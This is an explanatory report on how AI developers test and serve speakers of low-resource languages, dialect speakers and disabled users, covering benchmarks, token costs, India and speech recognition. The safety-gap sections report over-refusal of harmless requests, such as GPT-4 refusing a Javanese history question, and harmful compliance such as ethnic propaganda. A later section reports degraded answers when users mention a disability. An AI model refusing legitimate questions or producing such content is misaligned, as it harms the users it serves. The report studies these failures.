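Companies use the word "support" loosely. Google DeepMind claims support for more than 140 languages on *Gemma 4 31B*, the page for an open-weight model, but *Google releases powerful Gemma 4 models*, a post on Google's developer forum, lists just over 35 as supported "out-of-the-box". The larger number refers to the languages in the model's pretraining. A test in 14 languages, like OpenAI's, would cover about a tenth of those.

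A language may also seem supported because the company has translated its website into it. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is available in Swahili (about 200 million speakers), Latvian (fewer than two million) and Malayalam, which is spoken in southern India. All three versions open with the model's strengths in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The opening lines of the Swahili version include Astra's 98% score on a very hard mathematics test, but no information about how well it understands Swahili.

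Google's priorities look much the same. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented Google's newest large model as one for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". The Hacker News list of Anthropic's results puts all three multilingual tests on one line, but has separate entries for operating a computer, answering questions about office documents, legal work and patents. Businesses pay for these latter tasks, and the emphasis on them is to be expected because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses.

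Large customers can also run their own tests. Anthropic gave some customers early access to Fable 5 and published their feedback at launch. A bank with early access can try the model on its own helpdesk questions and complain before the launch, but the bank's account holders and a nurse in northern Nigeria can't.

Revenue only partly explains the emphasis on code and hacking. A program can check whether code runs, which makes coding tests easy to repeat. Hacking and biological weapons could also do enormous harm to people who have never used an assistant. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has long sections on both. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated GPT-6 Astra, it looked for unauthorised attacks on other people's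 software and sabotage of safety research. A Hausa speaker benefits from this work as much as anyone. But the work competes with other testing for the same engineers, and Google now sells cyber defence.

### Translated tests and local ones

The cheapest way to make a multilingual test is to translate an English one. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and professional translators have translated it into 14 languages. OpenAI's program marks each response by searching for the word "Answer" in the relevant language and reading off the choice, so no one who speaks the language has to read the response.

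Translating a test also makes its scores comparable across languages. If a model gets 90% in English and 75% in Swahili on the same questions, the gap must come from the language or from bad translation. A test written in Kenya would not allow this comparison, because its questions might be harder than the English ones.

A translated test covers only what its English-speaking writers thought worth asking. A question about the American constitution, translated into Hausa, measures whether a model can discuss American law in Hausa, but not whether it can correctly answer questions about which malaria drugs Nigerian clinics keep in stock or what a family there expects of a bride's uncle. IndQA avoids some of this problem because OpenAI built it with experts in Indian subjects. Building a test this way takes longer than translating one, and IndQA is of little use for testing how well a model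 serves Nigerians.

Translated safety tests can also miss serious harms. A test written for American users may not cover caste slurs in South Asia or ethnic incitement in East Africa. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) add in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that translation can remove the local cues that make a sentence threatening. A model might pass a translated test on suicide but fail to recognize the Hausa idiom for wanting to die.

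Translation errors can also distort the results. Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that severe mistranslations, confirmed by native speakers, accounted for some of the most extreme differences between languages. A model may look unsafe, or safe, because the translated request was garbled rather than because of its training.

A well-translated test can still measure the wrong skill. The gpt-oss-safeguard models read a written policy and decide whether a piece of content breaks it, but OpenAI's multilingual evaluation tested their general knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges that this does not directly measure how well they classify content. Anyone who wants to use them to moderate a Bengali forum would still have to test them on Bengali posts.

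### How large the safety gaps are

Lucas and colleagues argue that AI assistants are both more harmful and less useful for speakers of low-resource languages, a problem they call the Dual Curse. Their main figures come from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 in 19 languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 1% of the time in English and 35% of the time in low-resource languages, with rates of 38% in Igbo and 28% in Kamba, a Kenyan language. It followed instructions almost perfectly in English, but only about 80% of the time in low-resource languages.

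GPT-4 wrote ethnic propaganda in Javanese, a language with 83 million speakers, that it refused to write in English. It also declined to answer a student's question in Javanese about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, although it answered the same question fully in English. A safeguard trained on English can miss an unfamiliar slur and can also misclassify a history question as dangerous, so making it stricter would fix only the first fault.

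These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Lucas and colleagues attribute the Javanese example to GPT-5 in their opening lines, but the study they cite is from 2024, before that model existed, and they later attribute the same behaviour to GPT-4. More recent evidence suggests the problem persists in some form. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in 79 languages and found that safe behaviour in English did not reliably carry over to other languages.

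Koyejo's results are more mixed. The study collected 1.9 million responses to harmful requests from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages. Of these configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. The usual measure, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, combines several causes, so Koyejo separated the model's general robustness, the difficulty of the request, the difficulty of the language, and any extra gap for a particular request in a particular language. Models seemed to refuse different kinds of harm through largely the same mechanism. If so, safety training paid for by English-speaking customers could protect other users too, at least on harms common to both.

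A good safety score in a small language can also hide poor service, because a test made up of harmful requests can't distinguish a careful assistant from one that refuses nearly everything in, say, Swahili. Lucas and colleagues want companies to report safety and unjustified refusals together for each language. Google already measures both, but its card gives only an overall figure for unjustified refusals.

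Lucas and colleagues blame pretraining for much of the gap. They report that reward models choose the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance. A company that used such a reward model for RLHF in Igbo would be training its assistant on noise. They conclude that post-training alone cannot solve the problem, and cite reductions in harm of 78% to 89% when developers add safety material during pretraining.

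The reward-model figure shows only that existing reward models can't judge responses in these languages. They might learn to if companies paid for enough comparisons, so the cause could be low spending as well as scarce text.

### Why the tests are missing

Lucas and colleagues think incentives are part of the answer. Unless companies treat safety in many languages as a core requirement, they write, "teams will rationally underinvest in the long tail". They give no evidence from company budgets. Their review of 207 academic studies of AI safety suggests a wider cause, because 189 of them dealt only or mainly with English. Losing customers isn't a direct concern for university researchers. They may follow the companies' models and datasets, but they also have their own reasons to use English, such as the existing tests and the journals they publish in. The review covered only publications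 in English, so it probably missed some work on other languages.

A shortage of qualified reviewers limits testing in the smallest languages. It would be hard to find a Kamba speaker who can judge medical advice, understands a company's safety policy and is available at short notice. But the shortage poorly explains gaps in testing for languages with tens of millions of speakers. OpenAI found experts in 12 Indian languages for its IndQA benchmark.

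Frequent releases make the shortage worse. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its publications, lists the cards for the last two Flash models as dated August 13 and September 2, 20 days apart. No company could easily organise human reviews in 35 languages that often, so Google relies on automated grading, which may be unreliable in languages that models handle badly. Google could slow down, but its competitors might not, and the customers who pay most want the new coding model.

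The lack of good tests is becoming a weaker excuse for leaving languages untested. Koyejo used MultiJail, an existing dataset of harmful requests in ten languages, and companies could do the same. They may not need to test every language. When Koyejo left a language out of the analysis and then predicted which responses in it would be unsafe, the method ranked a random unsafe response above a random safe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 94% when the language was included. A company could use such predictions to decide where to send its few human reviewers first.

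The revenue hypothesis only partly predicts which languages are tested. OpenAI and Anthropic both use tests made specifically for Indian languages, although India has low revenue per user. India's enormous number of users, and the hope that more of them will pay later, could explain this. So could the availability of good tests, many already built by local researchers. The prospect of revenue is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in five African languages. OpenAI reported the results in the model's August 2024 system card, including those from a reading test written specifically for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

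Companies may also know more than they publish. Google must have results for individual languages, because it needs them to calculate a score across languages. An outsider who sees no Hausa score can't tell whether Google skipped the test or didn't publish the result. Google is guarded about other commercial information too. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of openness at AI companies, gave Google a score of zero on disclosing which of its products' usage data it trains on.

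One good reason to keep some of these results private is that a public ranking of languages by safety would help people find the weakest safeguards. Publishing rates of unjustified refusals carries much less of that risk. If an assistant refuses to answer a fifth of harmless medical questions in Javanese, publishing that figure would help Javanese speakers decide whether to rely on the assistant, and the company would have to explain the figure at its next launch review.

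## Language coverage and the money behind it

Bengali has more speakers than German, but machine translation researchers have studied it much less. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) surveyed published work and counted 25 studies of translation from German into English and 33 from English into German. They counted two studies of translation from Bengali into English and none from English into Bengali.

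They wanted a single figure for how well a technology serves the whole world. They started with utility, which is a system's score in one language divided by the highest possible score. A question-answering system that earns half the available marks in Telugu has a utility of 0.5 there. They then gave each language a share of the world's demand:

demand for a language = speakers^τ ÷ sum of speakers^τ over all languages

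The exponent τ (tau) controls how much population matters. At τ = 1, demand is proportional to the number of speakers, while at τ = 0, every language counts equally. Multiplying each language's utility by its demand and adding up the results gives a global score, which is 0 if the technology helps nobody and 1 if it works perfectly in every language.

Suppose the world had two languages, with 90 million and 10 million speakers, and a system had a utility of 0.8 in the larger and 0.2 in the smaller. It would score 0.74 at τ = 1 (weighting languages by speakers), 0.65 at τ = 0.5, and 0.5 at τ = 0 (weighting them equally). Raising the smaller language's utility to 0.8 would add only 0.06 to the score at τ = 1 but 0.3 at τ = 0, so a planner's choice of τ largely determines which language to work on next. In 2021, translation from English scored 0.25 at τ = 1 and about 0.005 at τ = 0.

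### Research papers and income

No value of τ accounts for money, so Blasi and colleagues tested the influence of money separately. They searched an archive of more than 60,000 research papers for mentions of each language, then tested whether the number of users or the users' combined GDP better predicted how many papers a language had. To estimate GDP, they assigned each language community a share of its country's GDP equal to its share of the population. For example, the 1.7 million speakers of Nahuatl make up about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so they assigned Nahuatl 1.3% of Mexico's GDP.

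GDP was a better predictor than the number of speakers. On the study's measure of predictive accuracy, a model that used the number of speakers scored 70 points lower than one that used GDP, with a standard error of 13. A model that used neither scored 437 points lower than the GDP model. The number of speakers therefore provides most of GDP's predictive power, and income adds a smaller but clear improvement.

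The two measures overlap because a language's estimated GDP is its number of speakers multiplied by the average income of their country. Ranking Mexico's languages by either measure therefore gives the same order. The comparison shows that researchers favour the languages of rich countries over equally large languages of poor ones, but it can't show what happens to a poor community inside a rich country.

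Papers are also a weak guide to company budgets. Companies build much of their language technology without publishing it, and academics have their own motives. For example, papers that covered more languages earned no more citations, so researchers gained little by adding a language. The study also predates ChatGPT. At the time, developers usually built a separate system for each task and could not count on one large model to handle them all.

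### Models that anyone can download

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with newer data for 6,003 languages. The researchers, most of them at the University of Cambridge, counted models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, using archived copies of the site from each December between 2020 and 2025.

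The researchers measured inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every language had the same number of models and 1 if one language had them all. The coefficient was 0.910. Many models are said to cover dozens or hundreds of languages, so the researchers also counted only those made for a single language, and the coefficient rose to 0.966. English gained as many as 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom of the ranking, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four.

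Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models (an R-squared of 0.304, on logarithmic scales). On the fitted line, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with around 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Igbo would have nearly five times as many models as Breton if both languages were on the fitted line.

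Income could explain the number of models for Breton and Igbo, but it explains other cases poorly. Wu Chinese, the language of Shanghai and its prosperous surroundings, has about 80 million speakers and ten models. Many indigenous languages of California and Queensland have none. Finland's Saami languages have far more models than would be expected from their populations, and so do Latin and Old English, which have no native speakers to sell to. Occhini and colleagues attribute the Saami models to the European Union's support for minority languages, and the Latin and Old English models to those languages' academic prestige and copyright-free texts. They also found that the number of models drops off more steeply after the 116th language in the ranking, and nearly all the languages above that point have official status somewhere.

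Companies sometimes support a language out of enthusiasm. In May 2013, Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, while Igbo and Somali had no machine translation.

The count does not measure quality, as Occhini and colleagues acknowledge. A student's abandoned experiment adds as much to it as a well-funded national project. The count also leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because their makers don't share them for download. One commercial assistant that wasn't designed for Igbo may serve an Igbo speaker better than ten poor models on Hugging Face.

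### How far accuracy falls outside English

The World Bank's August 2026 analysis, *How well does AI speak your language?*, compares each language's number of speakers with its number of web pages. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have relatively few. The World Bank concludes that models are often too inaccurate to be useful where knowledge is hardest to get, but its analysis measures web pages and gives no accuracy scores. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) made the same claim in May in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, citing a 2024 paper that is too old to describe current models.

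Newer tests show that the gap depends heavily on the model. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translate text through a sequence of languages and back, and judges score how much of the meaning survives. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 79.0 and 27.8. Errors build up with each translation, so these gaps are probably larger than a user would notice in a single answer.

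The best models lose less performance in low-resource languages on ordinary tasks. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for South-East Asia published in October, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages. Its scores for summarising articles were nearly the same in every group of languages. The performance of open-weight models dropped much more. In translation, where a lower score is better, the strongest commercial models scored 3.5 on low-resource languages, compared with 14.8 for a small Llama model.

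Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested 53 models on 30 languages, from Spanish to Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Each model translated 100 English sentences into each language and back. The quality of the results correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that developers use for pretraining. Models did much worse on low-resource languages, but the gap shrank with successive releases.

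Fluent writing can hide how poorly a model knows a language. Burkert and colleagues also paid linguists to write sentences that test rules English lacks, and asked models whether each contained a mistake. One Finnish sentence used "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan". On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The linguists had kept the sentences that fooled other models, so the score exaggerates how often a model would err on ordinary text. But the models mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences, so if a company uses AI judges instead of native speakers to grade answers, the judges may approve basic mistakes that a native speaker would catch.

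Burkert and colleagues work for RWS TrainAI, which sells language data to AI developers and benefits if developers think they need more of it. Researchers at Google, which sells models, reached more optimistic conclusions.

### What carries over from English

A model that learns algebra mostly from English text can often do algebra in Swahili. This effect, called cross-lingual transfer, is the strongest evidence that people can get useful AI models before their own language becomes profitable.

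*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer between languages in 20 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. A model's average score in other languages closely tracked its score in the original language, usually English, with an R-squared above 0.94 on every test. Rising scores in Swahili could therefore mean that the model transfers more of its ability from English, or only that it has improved at everything.

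The researchers separated these by asking a model each question ten times in the original language and ten times in each of the others. If a model solves a problem eight times out of ten in English and six in Swahili, three quarters of its ability has carried over. They fitted one such fraction to all the questions in a test, regardless of difficulty.

| Test | Languages besides English | Older models | Newer models |
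|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 10, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reasoning with academic knowledge | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

These are medians, and the newer group leaves out some recent models that behaved like older ones. The researchers report that they also found progress when they split the models strictly by date. More seriously, the questions may have leaked into the newer models' training data, which would raise their scores without improving transfer.

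Bajpai and colleagues found no such progress in the recall of facts. They used questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, translated into eleven others. About 79% of a model's ability carried over between languages that share a script, but only 62% between languages that don't. On the mathematics and reasoning tests, the script made little difference. They suggest that facts are harder to transfer because a model has to match names across scripts. They consider this a minor problem because an assistant can search the web, though a search will not help much if the answer has never been put online in any language.

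English-language habits can carry over along with the reasoning. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests. It had learned from data from high-income countries, where doctors order tests more freely. Better transfer alone would not stop an assistant from explaining a child's symptoms in excellent Hausa and then sending the family for three tests that the nearest clinic doesn't offer.

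Transfer also seems weaker for long tasks. Bajpai and colleagues expect larger gaps when a model works through many steps, because a small misunderstanding at one step affects the next. Companies now sell assistants largely for this kind of work. Progress on short mathematics questions may therefore overstate how well a shopkeeper in Dar es Salaam could use an agent to do the accounts in Swahili.

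### Paying by the token

Bengali and other languages need extra tokens because of how developers divide up text. Before training a model, a developer builds a vocabulary of tokens from strings of characters that occur often in a sample of text. Common English words usually get a token each. If the sample contains little Khmer, the language of Cambodia, the vocabulary has few whole Khmer words, and the model has to build the rest from small fragments.

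Suppose a Cambodian insurer sends a model 50 million characters of customer letters each month, at a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens. If the letters were in English, at five characters per token, they would use 10 million tokens and cost $30. According to Burkert and colleagues, Google's models use about 2.2 times as many tokens per character for Khmer, which would raise the bill to $66. They estimate that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with another provider's vocabulary, or roughly $400.

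The comparison with English is approximate, because a letter written in Khmer may need more or fewer characters than the same letter in English. Comparing providers avoids this problem, since they process the same text, and shows that much of the extra cost comes from the developer's vocabulary rather than the language itself. Google's models used at most 3.4 times as many tokens per character as for English in any language tested, while Mistral's and NVIDIA's used 10 to 13 times as many for Khmer and Tigrinya.

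Reasoning adds a further cost. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini models typically produced 15% to 20% more private reasoning when a question was not in the original language, though only about 5% more on mathematics. A customer who would have paid for 1,000 tokens of reasoning in English might pay for 1,150 to 1,200 in another language, even if the answer is just as good.

For people in the poorest countries, the price of tokens is a small obstacle compared with the price of getting online. Mahler and colleagues report that five gigabytes of mobile data would cost an average person in a low-income country more than 15% of their budget, or nearly half of what remains after food. In May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) puts low-income countries' share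 of ChatGPT use at under 1%.

A company that ignored revenue and divided its effort by number of users would therefore still do little for these countries. Some people there may stay away because the assistant works badly in their language, but most could not afford to use it much even if it worked well.

### India

India has many users but low revenue per user, so a company should invest heavily in the local languages if it sets priorities by number of users, but not if it sets them by current revenue.

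In November 2026, Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said that the country had become ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). He said that the Indian audience had doubled since January but gave no totals. OpenAI (2026) had reported more than 100 million weekly users there in February. Singh also did not say how many users pay, and he called turning them into subscribers a challenge.

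AI companies have tried several ways to attract Indian users and earn money from them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, its low-priced plan, in India before anywhere else, at 399 rupees a month (less than $5). It then gave the plan away for a year. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) lists similar free offers from Google and the search company Perplexity. The table shows the commercial steps alongside the companies' work on Indian languages.

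| Date | Work on Indian languages | Prices and advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, which needs only 1.56 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English | |
| August 2025 | | OpenAI launches Go in India |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI introduces IndQA, its test in 12 Indian languages | OpenAI makes Go free for a year from November 4 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic reports Claude Fable 5's score on MILU, a test in Indian languages; Google DeepMind researchers publish the transfer study, which covers Bengali and Telugu | |
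| August 2026 | | OpenAI brings advertising to India |
| November 2026 | | The first free years of Go end |

Current revenue is a poor explanation for OpenAI's interest in Indian languages, because at least some of the language work came before the money. A developer has to settle a model's vocabulary before pretraining, so OpenAI had made Bengali cheaper to process more than a year before it sold its cheap Go plan in India. It introduced IndQA at about the time it stopped charging new Go subscribers. In 2025, Pragya Misra, who leads OpenAI's public policy work in India, told the trade publication Storyboard18 that the company had made "a conscious effort" to serve Indians' needs better and that active users in India had more than tripled in a year.

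Expected revenue is a much better explanation for OpenAI's interest in India. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) described the free year of ChatGPT as a bid to capture a market of 1.4 billion people. In January 2026, OpenAI executive Christopher Lehane told Business Today (2026) that India mattered to the company for its "population, growth trajectory and global role", reasons that a company interested only in future profit could also give.

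The investment looks sensible even if very few Indians pay. At the hypothetical cost of $5 million per language used earlier, tuning a model for 12 Indian languages would cost $60 million. One million extra Go subscribers, equal to 1% of the weekly users OpenAI reported in February, would bring in that much in a little over a year, before the cost of answering their queries. India therefore easily meets the serve-or-skip condition.

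However, revenue from India does not necessarily depend on how well a model handles Indian languages. OpenAI ranks India among its top five countries for customers who build products on its models, and many of these developers work in English. Many subscribers may also use ChatGPT in English and would have paid without any tuning for Indian languages. Much of what OpenAI has announced for India concerns business adoption, training for workers and data centres, none of which requires its models to improve in languages such as Tamil.

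OpenAI seems to have introduced advertising in an order based more on revenue than on the number of users. According to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026), the company started in the United States in February, then expanded to eight other countries and to 31 in Europe before reaching India in late August. The eight included New Zealand, which has only about five million people. Advertisers' preference for people who spend more would explain this order, although differences in law and in local advertising businesses could also have affected it.

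IANS also reports that OpenAI does not place advertisements beside conversations about health, mental health or politics. This protects users from advertising when they are ill or frightened, but it also means those conversations earn nothing directly. A free user in Patna who asks about phones may bring in some revenue, while one who asks about a child's fever costs OpenAI money. The company still has a reason to answer the fever question well, because the parent may come back and ask about phones.

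Investment in Indian languages still seems to lag behind the number of speakers. Burkert and colleagues sorted their 30 languages into three tiers, and reserved the top one for those that receive dedicated post-training and evaluation from every major AI laboratory. Polish, with 40 million speakers, is in the top tier. Tamil, with 85 million, is in the second, and Assamese, with about 24 million, is in the third. But Polish also has about 40 times as many pages in Common Crawl as Tamil, so companies may have found it easier to work on.

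Now that the free offers have ended, the comparison over time described earlier is possible. Go subscriptions renew at 399 rupees a month unless the customer cancels, so OpenAI may suddenly be earning more from each Indian user. If its next models improve no faster in Marathi and Tamil than in languages with similar amounts of text but fewer paying speakers, cross-lingual transfer would be a likelier cause of those improvements than revenue.

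### Text, governments and revenue

Besides revenue, the most obvious explanation for poor service is a shortage of text, and the correlation of 0.86 between web pages and translation quality makes this explanation a strong one. But the amount of text in a language depends only loosely on how many people speak it. The last column of the table shows each language's share of web pages per speaker, relative to Tamil's.

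| Language | Speakers | Share of pages in Common Crawl | Pages per speaker, compared with Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 80 million | 0.010% | 0.2 times |
| Tamil | 85 million | 0.049% | 1 |
| Indonesian | 200 million | 1.10% | 10 times |
| Korean | 80 million | 0.84% | 18 times |
| Basque | 750,000 | 0.049% | 113 times |
| Icelandic | 370,000 | 0.038% | 178 times |

Burkert and colleagues warn that the software that identifies languages tends to miss pages in non-Latin scripts, so the true figure for Tamil may be higher. But Basque has as many pages as Tamil with less than a hundredth of the speakers, so Tamil would need more than a hundred times as many pages to match Basque per speaker.

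Text is scarce in some languages partly because income and state support were unequal in the past. Icelandic and Basque speakers live in rich places where their language has official status and where schools, broadcasters and public offices use it every day. Tagalog speakers live in a poorer country where much of the web is in English. An AI company that treated every web page alike would pass that inequality on to its users, even if it never considered its own revenue.

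State support has its clearest effect on languages that could never be profitable to serve, such as Breton and the Saami languages. Larger countries can also support their own models. The World Bank lists India's Sarvam AI among the models built from scratch to work better in local languages. But official status doesn't guarantee good service. Tamil, for example, is an official language in an Indian state with tens of millions of people, and in Sri Lanka and Singapore.

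Developers get very different results in the same languages, and scarce text can't explain the gap. All of them can download the same web archive, yet GPT-OSS-120B lost 51 points on low-resource languages in the round-trip test while Gemini 3 Flash lost 14. Gemini may be a larger model, and Google may have text that others lack. However, Bajpai and colleagues found that models of similar size from different developers also differed in how much carried over between languages, and they concluded that how a developer trains a model probably matters more than its size. Vocabularies also differ between developers. A company can therefore make Khmer considerably cheaper and more accurate using text that already exists.

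Commercial developers have the strongest reason to follow revenue, but their models tend to have smaller gaps between languages than open-weight models do. Likewise, in the earlier comparison of European languages, only the open-weight models consistently did better in languages with larger economies. One explanation is that commercial developers can afford larger models, which handle every language better. Another is that they sell one product worldwide and have more to gain from a new market than a laboratory that gives its model away.

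The best evidence that revenue affects companies' effort comes from comparing Korean with Indonesian. Indonesian has more than twice as many speakers and a larger share of web pages. Yet Burkert and colleagues put Korean in their top tier and Indonesian in the second, because every major laboratory does dedicated work on Korean. Population and the amount of text can't explain the laboratories' choice, but South Korea is a much richer country, with many more businesses and individuals who can pay for an assistant. Arabic also reached the top tier with less text than Indonesian, which could be because of its 370 million speakers, the wealth of the Gulf states, or both. The evidence is thin because the tiers rest on the researchers' own judgement of what laboratories do, but unlike counts of papers or public models, it concerns the companies' own work.

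## Disabled users and dialect speakers in rich markets

Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because a language with few paying speakers usually has few web pages too. This problem is much smaller for disabled people and dialect speakers in the United States. An accountant in Detroit with cerebral palsy and a teacher in Atlanta who speaks African American Language both live in the country that seems to supply about two thirds of Anthropic's revenue, and both use English, which has more web pages than any other language. If assistants serve them badly, the cause can't be a poor national market or a shortage of English text.

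The comparison isn't perfect, because disabled and Black Americans may bring in less revenue per person than other Americans. Disabled Americans are less likely to have a job, so fewer of them get an assistant through an employer, and Black Americans have lower incomes on average. Text in dialect and recordings of unusual speech are also scarce, but a company that wants them can pay people in Detroit and Atlanta to supply them.

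### Speech that assistants mishear

Dysarthria is slurred, slow or faint speech caused by poor muscle control. It can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, strokes or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerves that control movement. Many people with dysarthria also have trouble typing, so they have more to gain than most from an assistant they can talk to.

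Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on 732 phrases from eight speakers. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. It is usually below 5% for typical speech. GPT-4o's rate was under 1% for the two speakers with mild dysarthria. The lowest rate was about 18% for the two with moderate dysarthria, and all rates were above 51% for the four with severe dysarthria. GPT-4o sometimes transcribed slurred English as another language, and a short instruction to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60% to about 53%.

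Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, report that the lowest speech recognition error rates fell fivefold for typical speakers between 2008 and 2023 but only threefold for dysarthric speakers. They blame the slower progress on a lack of data. The largest suitable public collection in English held 22 hours of speech from 16 people, while OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio. The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois, has since recorded many more speakers. When 22 teams competed to build recognisers with its data, the winner got 8.1% of words wrong on new speakers, compared with 17.8% for an unmodified version of Whisper.

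In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper approach, giving ten recent models a written note about each speaker's diagnosis and manner of speaking. The notes made little difference or made the transcripts worse. But fine-tuning one model on the project's recordings cut its word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers it had not heard. Moure and colleagues conclude that the models did badly because their training data lacked similar speech, not because of a fundamental limitation.

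*Cripping AI* (2026) argues that developers optimise speech systems for fluency and speed, and that these systems often have great difficulty with stuttering. A voice assistant has to guess when someone has finished speaking, and a stutter can stop a speaker mid-word. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which tests voice agents on hesitant speech, pauses were the hardest kind of hesitation for most systems. xAI's Grok completed only a third of the tasks with pauses. The test used ordinary hesitations, so people who stutter may well fare worse.

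### Signing, screen readers and communication aids

American Sign Language has a different grammar from English and is a different language from British Sign Language. It has no widely used written form, so a developer can't gather it from web pages. A model needs video of many signers, with translations by people fluent in both languages, and each national sign language needs its own collection. The multilingual capability tests described earlier all use written text, so a company's model could do well on all of them without understanding any sign language. Deaf signers can type in English, but for many of them it is a second language.

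Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. It depends on hidden labels, and if a developer leaves one out, the user may hear only the word "button". *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports interviews with 19 blind and low-vision Americans who use AI tools. Participants described unlabelled text boxes, unclear buttons and broken copy-and-paste. One could hear an assistant's answer but couldn't find it again to copy it. Participants also said that accessibility had improved significantly over time. The researchers chose people with experience of these tools, so the study would have missed anyone who had quickly given up on them because of these problems.

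Screen-reader labels cost very little to add, and blind individuals aren't the only customers who want them. Schools and public bodies often ask software sellers for an accessibility report before they buy, partly because of accessibility law. Google's *Gemini Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025) covers the web version of Gemini for education, which testers tried with a screen reader. A university with one blind student may therefore give Google more reason to fix a button than that student's subscription would.

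An assistant's answer can be unreliable even when the label is correct. Many blind people use assistants to describe photographs or read documents, and they often can't check the result independently. Dey and colleagues found that people reserved AI for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and preferred a human for medical, financial and navigation questions.

Privacy also matters more for sensitive documents such as bank statements. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents said they would rather have an AI tool than a person read them sensitive documents, provided that the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI if a technology company would receive the images. Companies that train on users' data have a commercial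 reason not to offer this privacy.

The American Foundation for the Blind's August 2026 report, *Innovation for Access*, also covers communication aids, which speak for people who can't easily speak themselves. A language model can turn a few typed letters into a full sentence, which saves a slow typist much effort. But Taheri and colleagues note earlier findings that such models can impede communication as well as help it. A model that has learned from other people's sentences may suggest something fluent that the user would never say.

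### When a user mentions a disability

Disabled people often have to tell an assistant something about their disability to get useful help. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled American adults, most of whom used assistants regularly. The interviewees usually described a need instead of naming a diagnosis, for example by asking for wheelchair-accessible date ideas.

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested how mentioning a disability changes a model's answers. They wrote 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home, and nine further versions of each that mentioned a type of disability. They put all of these to 21 models, and another model judged the answers for accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity. The table shows how often the answer scored at least 5% lower when the question mentioned a disability.

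| Model | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| Cohere Command-A | 54% |

These figures overstate the overall harm, because they leave out any answers that improved. For Llama-3.1-8B, though, the average score also fell significantly when the questions mentioned visual impairment. Some of its mistakes were basic, such as suggesting wheelchair accommodations to blind people, and Braille or text-to-speech software to deaf people. For most models, more than half of the answers also became more negative in tone, but the software measured tone by counting positive and negative words, and an answer about an impairment can hardly avoid some negative ones.

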